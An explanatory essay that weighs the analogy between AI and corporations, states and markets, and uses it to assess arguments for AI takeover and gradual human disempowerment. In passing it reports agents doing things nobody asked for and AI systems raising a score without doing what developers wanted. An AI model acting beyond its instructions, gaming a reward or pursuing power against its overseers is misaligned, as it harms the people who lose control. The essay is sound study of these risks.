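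Alexander objects to what Chiang infers from this. Fusion power plants would resemble stars because the same process would power both, but it would be strange to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build another kind. If anything, stars show that fusion works. The resemblance gives no reason to think that a fusion plant would be safe. Likewise, if companies really do pursue a target at everyone else's expense, then such agents can exist, and a computer system could be the next one.

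Alexander also distrusts the diagnosis of projection, which means attributing one's own faults to somebody else. He complains about amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must secretly hate them herself, and are then shocked to learn that the husband was abusing the children. A fear can fit a psychological theory and still be correct. Alexander adds that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the fear of AI before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

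Several commenters on Alexander's post defended Chiang, saying he was writing about capitalism and had used the billionaires' nightmare only to show what was wrong with their companies. Most of the essay does read that way. But Chiang also says that the fears don't reflect a real threat, and to support that claim he needs a reason to expect AI to be safe.

He offers two. One is that "superintelligence" is vague enough to cover almost anything, including a kindly genie or a mathematician who works only on incomprehensible theorems. That may be so, but as one of Alexander's readers pointed out, a harmless mathematician in one laboratory would not stop a dangerous system in another.

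The other is that a superintelligent system ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest. Chiang's own account of companies counts against this, since a company can employ thousands of insightful people and still act as if it had no insight. Knowing that an action is harmful does not supply a motive to avoid it. Cigarette makers knew for decades that smoking was harmful and kept selling cigarettes.

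Chiang's priorities were easier to defend than his forecast, since in 2017 the big technology companies were already powerful and superintelligence did not exist. It is now harder to worry about one instead of the other, because Google, whose services worried him more than its AI research, is now also a leading AI developer.

### Very old, very slow AI

In *Dude you broke the Future*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the novelist Charles Stross calls companies "very old, very slow AIs". He dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let people register a company for a fee instead of obtaining a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He describes a company as a legal person with goals and a life cycle. It keeps an employee only while that employee does the job more efficiently than software could, and it can replace any employee, much as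 a body replaces its cells.

Stross compares companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into them. Each company has a stated goal, such as making cars, but all of them share the unstated goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust. A carmaker usually earns revenue by selling cars that people want, but sometimes it can earn more by changing its surroundings, for example by lobbying for laws that favour roads over railways. Stross treats the car, oil, road-building and insurance industries as one system, which kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents as a side effect of selling cars.

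If companies are slow AI, their history should help forecast the behaviour of fast AI and how well governments will restrain it. Stross credits regulators with seat belts and crumple zones. But regulators need staff who understand an industry, and most of those people have worked in it and still have friends there. Regulation is also slow. In 2011, the European Union began requiring websites to warn visitors about cookies (small files used to track them), but tracking methods that did not need cookies were already widespread. Uber had been in business for eight years before Europe's top court ruled that it was a taxi service.

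Stross says these checks work badly on companies and would work even worse on "true AIs", which would change too fast for the law to keep up. So he thinks companies and AI go wrong for similar reasons, but not that the same remedies will be enough. He concedes the difference in speed by including the word "slow" in his slogan, and that difference could matter more than all the similarities.

Companies also resemble a paperclip maximiser less closely than the slogan suggests. A paperclip maximiser has one goal, while Stross admits that real companies have several, including whatever the person in charge wants. Shareholders can replace that person with someone who may want something else. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has used the similarity to object to the argument for expecting an AI takeover, while Yudkowsky has listed ways in which a company differs from a superintelligence.

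In 2017, Stross saw little evidence that self-directed AI would arrive soon. He expected tools that improve themselves and that nobody can understand. He used the history of companies as a guide to what those tools would do to society, and his argument did not depend on the tools having minds.

### What a price leaves out

Another group of writers bases the comparison on how these systems handle information. Suppose a drought ruins half of Brazil's coffee crop. The price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Leeds buys less of it without hearing about the drought. The price summarises countless facts about weather, wages, shipping and taste in one number that she can act on, but nearly all the detail is lost. Nobody could work back from the number to the farmer who lost his land. The price is an example of a coarse-graining, a representation of something complicated that keeps only a few important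 features.

A government form can also leave out details that matter. It may have a box for the number of children in a household but no space to explain that a boy spends half of each week with his grandmother. An official who sees only the form has to count him as living there or not, and the family's benefits may depend on which. The East India Company's revenue figures also left out much of what was happening in Bengal, and in 1770 they held up while people starved.

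Coarse-grainings also create winners and losers. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it themselves. This helped honest traders, but the owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crops, could raise a poor batch to a higher grade by mixing in just enough good grain. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how, because the system looked like a technical matter.

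Richard Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, groups AI with bureaucracies and markets as systems of the same kind. Each reduces reality to narrow inputs, such as bits, entries on forms or prices, and then finds patterns in them without understanding their causes. This lets them process far more information than a person can, but it also makes them rigid. People complain that AI is opaque, lacks common sense or might escape control, and Danzig argues that they have long said the same about bureaucracies and markets. Both seemed unnatural when they were new, and people got used to them after a painful transition.

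Danzig advises supervising AI like a junior official. Engineers usually design a machine carefully, test it and then approve it. A government department trains a new official but keeps checking her work through probation, supervision and audits, and then promotes or removes her. Danzig thinks AI systems that keep changing and meet situations nobody predicted need the same continued checking.

The advice is sensible, but it does not show that supervision will be enough. Danzig concedes that controls on bureaucracies and markets developed alongside them over centuries, and that AI will leave people less time to react. Probation also works partly because the official wants to keep her job, and an AI system may have no equivalent motive. Some of Danzig's analysis is also out of date. He wrote before ChatGPT and considered insight into causes an exclusively human power, but AI agents can now trace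 a fault in a program to its cause, change the code and run the program again to see whether they were right.

### A market or a mind?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, apply the same reasoning to large models, the systems behind chatbots, which developers train on vast amounts of text, images and other data. They say a large model summarises what people have written and loses detail in the process, much as a price does with what people make and want. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a cover letter is indirectly in contact with thousands of earlier job applicants, though the software hides them. Libraries and markets also let people use what strangers know, so Farrell and his colleagues think the history of these institutions is a better guide to AI than speculation about superintelligent agents. They accept that an artificial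 agent is possible in principle, but deny that making current models larger will produce one.

In the later essay, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error, a mistake about what sort of thing something is, to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They also think that the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution, a view that sounds much like Runciman's.

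However, the two positions are nearly opposite. Runciman thinks AI resembles the state because both are agents. Farrell and Shalizi think AI resembles markets and bureaucracies because none of them has intentions, although people have long talked as if they did. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, an AI takeover would be impossible rather than familiar, at least with anything like today's technology, because no system would have aims of its own to pursue against anyone's will. Power grabs and gradual disempowerment would still be possible, since neither requires the AI to want anything.

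Farrell and Shalizi believe the error is already doing harm. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, Musk's project to cut back the US government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that this was not an issue, because AI with human-level general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

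Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will give rulers perfect control over their officials. If China's leaders start judging junior officials by AI-written reports, the officials will try to influence what the AI reads. A state that frightens its critics into silence also loses the data it needs to predict unrest. Much of an official's work is choosing between goals that share no common unit, such as weapons and civilian supplies in wartime, and no calculation can settle that choice unless somebody first decides how much each goal matters. Their "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies equipped with AI will be harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope.

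### What AI agents change

A large model by itself only produces text or images, but developers now build agents by running models in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as searching for a file or running a command, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result before the model proposes the next one. An agent can work through a long task this way with little help. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky had mostly looked for things that AI could not do, but in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (2026) he calls the agent Claude Code a game-changer for social scientists. Salvaggio says in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026) that the turn towards agents makes critical thinking about language models more complex. According to New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell acknowledged in August 2025 that models had improved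 but kept to his thesis.

Part of that thesis still holds for agents. An agent depends on a model that learned from human writing, and it will probably still do worst in situations that were rare in its training. But developers also train models to succeed at tasks, which nobody does with a library. For example, they reward a model for writing a program that passes its tests. This favours whatever works, including methods that no person ever wrote down.

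The denial of agency is harder to defend. A self-driving car can steer by a road map even though the map itself cannot drive. Farrell and Shalizi could fairly reply that today's agents are not self-motivated, because people start them and set their tasks. But a takeover requires only that a system pursue an aim its operators do not share, and do so well enough that they cannot stop it. In experiments, some recent agents have already done things that nobody asked for, and the people who have to deal with this behaviour face much the same problem whether it is called a motive or a malfunction.

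Farrell and Shalizi could also argue from research they cite, which suggests that models become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. A system that keeps losing track of its aim would be bad at plotting a takeover, though it could still cause serious accidents. But an agent has to stick to one aim to finish a long task, so this argument weakens as agents become able to complete longer tasks.

Their point about lost information is true of any ruler, human or artificial, but it bears more on how AI would govern than on whether it could take power. The East India Company was unaware of much of what happened in Bengal, yet it kept power there for decades after the famine. The Chinese Communist Party is still in power despite a worse case, which Farrell and Shalizi mention. Under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million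 people starved.

### Precedents that raise the alarm

Similarities between AI and past dangers can also be a reason to worry more about AI. Superintelligence has never existed, so warnings about it are easy to dismiss as fantasy. Some people who take the warnings seriously respond by breaking the danger into parts and looking for historical examples of each.

Rulers have often lost control of the forces they created to protect themselves. The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperors, but in 193 it murdered the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline it, and auctioned off the throne. The Ottoman sultans tried to prevent this by taking boys from Christian families, converting them to Islam, raising them in barracks and making them the sultan's personal slaves, so that they would have no other loyalties. These soldiers, the Janissaries, were highly disciplined for generations, but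 later they became rich and powerful in Istanbul, blocked military reforms and killed Sultan Osman II. Their history gives some reason to doubt that the right training will keep AI systems loyal permanently.

Organisations have also met targets in ways that defeated their purpose. Milk buyers in China checked for protein by measuring nitrogen, which is cheaper to test for. Some suppliers therefore added melamine, a toxic industrial chemical rich in nitrogen. The milk passed the test but poisoned children who drank it. An AI system rewarded for a high score could similarly raise the score without doing what its developers wanted.

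People who collect such cases agree with Chiang that the feared AI behaves like a company, and they also compare it to mercenaries and conquerors. But they tell their readers to worry about AI, whereas Chiang tells his to worry about companies. The precedents help to show that the danger is possible, since people and organisations have already done most of the things that AI might do.

Historical cases of guards turning on their rulers are less useful for judging how likely betrayal is. Anyone who searches history for treacherous guards will find plenty, but tend to overlook the guards who did their job. The Swiss Guard, for example, has served the popes for over 500 years without overthrowing one. To estimate the risk from such cases, historians would have to count the loyal guards as well.

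Most of the precedents also came to an end. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries in 1826 using other troops who were willing to fire on them. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec Empire with a small Spanish force and many local allies. Both outcomes depended at every stage on people who could have refused or changed sides. So anyone who uses these cases to argue that AI could seize power also has to explain why nobody would eventually take it back.

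## Does the argument for AI takeover prove too much about corporations?

If companies resemble the AI systems that people fear, an argument that those systems will take over ought to predict that companies will too. To check this, Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, took the usual argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI and put "corporation" in place of "AI system". The original has three premises:

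1. If people build AI systems more capable than any human, those systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they act to bring about particular outcomes.
2. Their goals will probably be terrible for people.
3. Such systems could take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power.

Each premise has some support. Customers will pay for a system that can take a goal and work out the steps itself. Nobody knows a reliable way to give a system exactly the goals people want, and some bad goals are useful at first. For example, a system built only to maximise a company's revenue could serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue at everyone else's expense. Intelligence helps with getting money and influence, so systems far more intelligent than people should end up with more of both.

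Most of the argument still sounds right when applied to companies. A company acts to make money, which is not the same as making people's lives go well. It can do things that no individual can, and it seeks power. The argument therefore implies that companies will probably destroy humanity or take over its future. Grace accepts that companies cause real problems but points out that we do not generally consider them that deadly. If the premises hold for companies but the conclusion does not, the argument has a gap, and it has the same gap when applied to AI.

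Grace suggests three possible explanations for why companies have not taken over. They consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent. They may not be clever enough. Or they may not pursue one goal consistently enough. Anyone who relies on one of these explanations has to add it to the argument as a premise and show that AI will be different in that respect. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 list from her research group, AI Impacts, still includes the objection about companies.

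### Is the conclusion false for companies?

Grace's objection works only if companies aren't that dangerous. In the comments about *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the forum LessWrong, one reader denied that companies' harmlessness needs explaining, arguing that some obviously could threaten humanity's survival if nobody kept them in check. Another reader asked what keeps them in check, and whether it could also restrain AI.

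The East India Company supports the first reader's view. No state in Bengal was strong enough to stop it, and it took control of the society's important decisions against the will of most people there. Modern companies operate under governments that would not let them keep a private army, let alone nuclear weapons. Those governments are therefore partly responsible for companies' fairly good behaviour, which is little evidence of how companies would behave without them.

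*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that governments are the better comparison because the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them many times. No government has ever ruled everybody, and none seems to last forever, but the reply considers it plausible, though not probable, that new technology will change this. Its author adds in a comment that someone advising a planet that had never had any organisation larger than a family would be mistaken to tell its people only about companies.

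The reply concludes that the record of governments could support either side, which weakens Grace's objection but does not remove it. Governments have had enough nuclear weapons to threaten civilisation for only about seventy years, which is a short time to go without a disaster. We would also see no such disaster in the record however great the danger had been, because nobody would have survived to record one. But many governments have had appalling goals and considerable power, and none of them took over the world.

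### What the people inside can prevent

*Companies as proto-ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) questions whether being made up of people makes companies safe. Most employees would like to treat others well, but their companies still fund climate change denial or cheat on emissions tests.

But the people inside a corporation may still prevent the very worst outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI. Even a tobacco company consists entirely of humans, who might balk if their employer tried to turn them into paperclips. The cigarette makers' executives could profit from other people's lung cancer, but not from the end of the world. An AI system has no body or family to protect, so it would lack this reason to stop. Employees' power to prevent lesser harms depends on how much their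 employer needs them.

Companies also have members whom the law can punish. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems should become legal persons, argues that the comparison with companies fails because people can trace a company's decisions to its human agents and shareholders. Courts can also look past the company to the people behind it when somebody uses it to commit fraud. AI agents can form something like an organisation without such members. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that groups of agents divide work and follow routines much as companies do, but run on protocols, memory and tools instead of human motivation, trust and moral agency.

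### Are companies superintelligent?

Some writers think companies are already superintelligent, and so deny that they lack the intelligence to take over. The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, says superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. He counts corporations, democracies and religions, since they have abilities that individuals lack (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also calls human organisations superintelligent and suggests that many AI agents could combine in a similar way. In *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Kuipers had already described corporations as intelligent agents that share the planet with us. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small and wanted people to work on making companies behave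 responsibly.

Whether these writers are right depends on the kind of superintelligence. In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguishes thinking faster than people, thinking better, and combining many minds. AISafety.info, an introductory website, places companies closest to the third, although Bostrom reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems far more powerful than any existing group. A company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein did largely alone.

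Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes tasks that people can divide among themselves from tasks that they can't. No Boeing engineer working alone could design an airliner as good as the company's, because hundreds of people can work on the wings, engines and controls at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

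A simple calculation shows why extra people help so little with such tasks. Suppose every employee proposes one strategy, the quality of the proposals follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the company always picks the best one. On average, the best proposal will score about 123 with 10 employees, 138 with 100, and 149 with 1,000. Going from 100 employees to 1,000 therefore adds 11 points, about half the 23 points gained by going from one employee to 10. Real companies do worse, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and managers sometimes choose the wrong one.

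Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee. If so, companies are superhuman at producing things but not at outwitting people, and a takeover would require a lot of that.

A company gets remarkable results by organising ordinary minds, whereas the AI agents of late 2026 get most of theirs from individual ability. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes how OpenAI has run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. OpenAI's researchers still find it hard to make agents coordinate productively, because agents trained together easily fall into working separately instead of dividing up the job. The paper cites an estimate that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs, and that the rest came from single agents that can work on a problem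 for a long time.

Grace gives a reason to think that organisation matters more than individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because people have shared and accumulated discoveries. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. So an AI system somewhat smarter than any person might contribute a lot to one research project, but it would not match a whole society. Grace guesses that AI systems will nevertheless be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating. The evidence from 2026 so far gives little support to her guess about coordination.

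*Organizing Intelligence* also uses an economic model to work out what better coordination would change. In one example, two firms of seven people each produce 182.0 units between them, but a merged firm of fourteen produces only 175.7, even though it has managers to coordinate the work. These diminishing returns limit how large a firm can usefully grow, which leaves room for rivals. Past a certain level of coordination ability, though, returns increase with size, so one large system produces more than two systems half its size. *Organizing Intelligence* reserves the term "ASI" for systems that cross this threshold and surpass every human at both the model's tasks and coordination.

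This is a more precise candidate for a boiling point than most, because it depends on whether average output rises or falls as a group of agents grows, which can be measured. But the threshold comes from a model of a very simple economy, and no known system has crossed it.

### One aim or many?

Companies also struggle to pursue a single goal because their members want different things. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of going to prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, as Yudkowsky imagines, the people who arranged it would bear most of the legal risk, but much of the benefit would go to others. An AI system with one goal and no private interests would not have this conflict.

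Advanced AI might be good at achieving a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. Grace imagines a system that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans, forecasts and studies the competition, but it does not develop technology to control shoppers' brains, because nothing in its training led it to look for such extreme methods.

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suspects that greater intelligence makes behaviour less coherent, so that a very clever AI system would be "a hot mess". Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked a small group of scientists to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Some ranked them by intelligence and others by how well a single consistent goal explained their behaviour. Within each category, including organisations, those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. However, the scientists often disagreed about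 what was coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein warns that people may mistake a plan they cannot understand for confusion.

With Sohl-Dickstein, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question many times. If it picks the same wrong answer each time, its error is bias, and if its answers vary, part of the error is variance. The study uses the formulas

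error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

so a score of 0 means that the errors are entirely systematic, and a score of 1 means that they are entirely random. The models, which dated from mid-2025 or earlier, became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks but not on hard ones. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

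*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this score has little to do with danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever be wrong, but its incoherence would be almost 1. A broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply, the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

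The critics are right about the score. It describes what a model's errors are like, and the tests need a known correct answer, so they could easily miss a hidden goal. Organisations have also become powerful despite being incoherent. One commenter on the critique points out that Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. The East India Company ruled Bengal while some of its employees were cornering the grain markets for themselves.

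### Rivals and self-improvement

Every company has to deal with other companies, governments, trading partners and the public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff and are often just as clever. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system might escape this constraint by improving itself. A two-month lead over the next laboratory is small while people do the research, but if the leading laboratory's system could redesign itself at machine speed, it might become vastly more capable before the second laboratory caught up.

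A company can't do this because most of its thinking happens in its employees' brains, which it can't redesign. Yudkowsky adds that companies seldom try even modest improvements to how they think. For example, very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. He suspects the results embarrass overconfident managers. Attempts at reform tend to produce more bureaucracy.

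However, a feedback loop does not have to be fast. Grace points out that technology already helps to improve technology without causing explosive progress. Rival laboratories and governments would also use AI, so a system that could easily have overpowered the world of 2022 might face much stronger opposition later.

It may also be hard to tell how many rivals an AI system has. A company cannot duplicate its most devoted employee, but a developer can sell the same AI agent to a thousand firms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that such copies may make the same mistakes, so their errors would not cancel out across the economy. If the agent were misaligned, its copies could be misaligned too, and a thousand competing firms would then offer less protection than their number suggests.

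### What the differences repair

The table compares a company with today's agents and with the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky describes. "Known" marks what people have observed, and "assumed" marks premises of the argument for takeover.

| Property | Corporation | AI agents of late 2026 | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the thinking | Known: mostly people | Known: software, with people setting the tasks | Assumed: software that no longer needs people |
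| Tasks that many can share | Known: far better than one person | Known: thousands can work at once, but they coordinate badly | Assumed: copies cooperate perfectly |
| Tasks that need one excellent mind | Known: about as good as its best employee | Known: have solved mathematical problems that no person had. Assumed: will become as good at strategy | True by definition: better than any person |
| Speed | Known: no faster than its staff when they cannot split the task | Known: much faster than people at many computer tasks | Assumed: acts before people can react |
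| Unity of aim | Known: owners, managers and staff want different things | Known: models from 2025 made less consistent errors the longer they worked. Unknown: whether any have lasting aims of their own | Assumed: one stable aim |
| Rivals | Known: many equals, and governments above them | Known: several developers have models of similar ability | Assumed: a lead that no rival can close |
| Redesigning its own thinking | Known: cannot redesign its employees' brains | Known: help people to build new models | Assumed: improves itself without people |

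The middle columns are enough to explain why the argument fails for companies. A company has divided aims, many rivals and no special gift for strategy, so it is not surprising that none has taken over the world. The argument can still apply to AI, but only if AI systems escape those limits, and most of the last column is a forecast. Yudkowsky's list therefore fixes the argument's logic by adding claims that its supporters must prove.

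How much riskier AI is than corporations depends on which of the differences between them a takeover would require. Suppose that AI has an even chance of gaining each of four advantages: great speed, a single aim, a decisive lead and the ability to improve itself. If the chances are independent and a takeover requires all four, AI has a one in sixteen chance of getting what it needs, or about 6%. If any one of them is enough, the chance is fifteen in sixteen, or about 94%. The chances are not independent, since a system that could improve itself would probably also gain speed and a lead. But people who agree about every row of the table could still disagree greatly about the risk, and Yudkowsky's list does not show which rows are essential.

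Some of the missing premises have become easier to defend since 2022. Grace thought then that the AI economy might consist mostly of systems that turn an input into an output, such as a request into a picture, without trying to achieve anything in the world. Companies might easily have avoided building agents, but they set out to build them and succeeded. This supports the premise that advanced AI will be goal-directed, at least in the modest sense of working towards the goal someone sets it. It gives much less support to the premise that the goals will be terrible.

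### Precedented, therefore harmless

Yudkowsky says that people who find the comparison with companies reassuring are committing a fallacy he calls "precedented, therefore harmless". His example, in *Harmless supernova*, is someone who argues that a supernova would be manageable because hydrogen bombs also release heat by fusing light elements, and society has managed to regulate those. Supernovas and hydrogen bombs belong on the same scale, but that doesn't mean the same precautions will work for both.

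The charge is fair against anyone who says that superintelligence would be no more dangerous than companies simply because companies came first. It does not apply to Grace, who never infers that AI is safe. It is also reasonable to treat precedents as evidence. If many goal-directed organisations have sought power and none has taken over the world, that is some reason to doubt that goals and power-seeking are enough for a takeover. The more closely AI systems resemble those organisations, the stronger that reason is.

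The supernova example also makes the question look easier than it is. Physicists can calculate that a supernova releases more than 10²⁶ times as much energy as the largest hydrogen bomb, so a bomb shelter clearly wouldn't help, but nobody can yet measure how far a superintelligence would exceed a company in the abilities that matter for seizing power.

Yudkowsky also accuses people who say that "corporations are the real danger" of derailing the discussion, unless they have first argued that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable. That is reasonable if they mean that AI is not a danger. But it is too strict if they only mean that they would rather spend their time on companies, which already do harm that people know how to reduce.

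## What happens when power no longer needs willing people?

A company or a state stops working if all its employees stay at home. The main argument for treating AI takeover as a new kind of danger is that AI could remove this dependence on people, along with the bargaining power it has given them.

Ball (2026) applies the argument to governments in *Introducing Intelligence Age*. Dean Ball works at OpenAI, a leading AI developer, but was giving a personal view. Holding political power means controlling the legitimate use of force, which has always required soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy. Taxes on people's wages or produce paid for them. Ball thinks a state may soon be able to use force without the cooperation of soldiers or police, automate much of its bureaucracy and raise its revenue from data centres. It would then no longer need a bargain with society as a whole, and people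 could lose their influence even if they kept the right to vote.

Ball quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote that rulers, in both despotic and free governments, have "nothing to support them" except popular opinion. Even a tyrant needs soldiers who believe in him, or who at least believe that the other soldiers do. So the need for cooperation can't explain why some people are free and others are not. It only limits how badly a ruler can treat the people he relies on, and the limit has often been loose, as the famine under Mao showed.

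### Controls that nobody designed

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to the economy and culture. They say people keep these systems roughly in line with what people want through explicit and implicit controls. Explicit controls are deliberate, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit controls arise because the systems depend on human work and choices, so they operate even when nobody is trying to influence the systems. Implicit controls are easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without them.

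In a rich country, almost anyone can buy a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it because they want wages, and customers can pay for it because they earn wages too. Pay for work has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. (The figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending.) The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people, and it usually gives them what they want even if nobody involved is especially kind.

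If AI does the work instead, people could lose their influence over powerful organisations. Workers would earn less and have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes and boycotts would lose their force, because employers could replace strikers with AI and customers would have less money to withhold. An industry that most people would be ashamed to work in could use AI instead. Earlier machines replaced less of what people do. Calculators took over arithmetic, but somebody still had to work out which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both.

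People could become richer and weaker at the same time. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, of which workers earn $60 billion. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, but the workers' share falls from 60% to 10%, so they earn $100 billion. They can buy two-thirds more coffee if its price stays the same, but only a sixth as much land if land prices rise tenfold along with the economy. The relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could become absolute in this way. AI systems would bid against people for land, energy and raw materials, and people might be unable to afford some necessities.

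Competition would drive these changes. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI worker takes only more computing power. People also stop investing in skills they expect AI to make worthless, which makes the expectation more likely to come true. The early signs might be encouraging. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task.

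Kulveit and colleagues see the same kind of dependence in government. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They also needed officials, who use judgement when applying rules to people, and security forces, who can refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. A state with AI would need fewer of these people and might detect a protest movement early enough to stop it. The researchers add that laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI's help.

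The argument about culture is less familiar. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers, such as a ban on eating, tended to die out with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat an idea, it might spread even if it harms its human followers or has few of them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the stories became training data for later models. Several of those models, including some from other companies, could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. However, people did most of the spreading in this case, because they found Sydney fascinating.

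If AI takes people's jobs, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this would only shift the burden from the economy to the government, at a time when the government itself needs people less. Citizens who live on state payments have less influence over the state than taxpayers do, and the state has more power over them.

### Would people still own the machines?

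*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, objects that people can lose their jobs without losing their income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to build more computers. Governments could also tax the wages at over 50% and give people the proceeds. On this view, economic power would probably become much more concentrated among people, but humanity as a whole would probably keep it.

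In the imaginary economy, this means somebody still receives the other $900 billion. The objection is good, and Kulveit and colleagues don't explain in much detail how shareholders would lose control of what they own. They do mention the English landed aristocracy, who were very rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Ownership also depends on courts and police who will enforce it. A shareholder who understands nothing about an automated company, and who relies on an automated court to protect her shares, may have less control over the company than her shares entitle her to.

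Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit and colleagues, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be a good thing. He argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people think it was bad when the aristocracy did. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their grandchildren could join those people by taking jobs, starting companies and voting. If AI takes over nearly all useful work, people who lose their place will have no such group to join.

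Even if the owners keep control, most people own little. Someone with no shares, whose work nobody needs, would depend on the generosity of shareholders or on a government with less reason to listen to her. The objection is a reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment of the whole species and more about power concentration. It doesn't support the continuity view, because in both cases most people would have lost the bargaining power that came from being needed.

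### Is it only the end of an old trend?

In an online exchange about the paper, one critic agreed with most of it but thought it neglected the important question of what makes the risk from AI distinct. The critic argued that people have long been losing power to bureaucracies and corporations, and that gradual disempowerment would continue this trend. One reply was that bureaucracies and corporations have had to keep some people happy and healthy enough to run them. This puts no firm limit on how much power they can take, but it tends to leave those people something to bargain with.

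The critic found this incomplete because corporations can only do what they can convince people to do. Their directors have at least somewhat human values, and their employees can report wrongdoing and are afraid to break the law. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper already makes this point, since an organisation that runs on people is limited to actions that people can think of and are willing to carry out.

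The answer did not settle the critic's better objection. Removing the last people from decisions would be new, the critic argued, but it would lead to disaster only if the AI systems that replaced them had the wrong aims. If so, the new danger is misaligned AI, which is already a familiar concern, and it would come at the end of a process that companies and states began long ago.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even while each AI system follows its instructions. Suppose a finance minister asks an obedient AI system how to collect as much revenue as possible with as little trouble as possible. It advises her to tax a few data centres and leave everybody else alone. The public is delighted, but the minister now needs the public much less than she did. This happens without anyone disobeying her and without any system having aims of its own.

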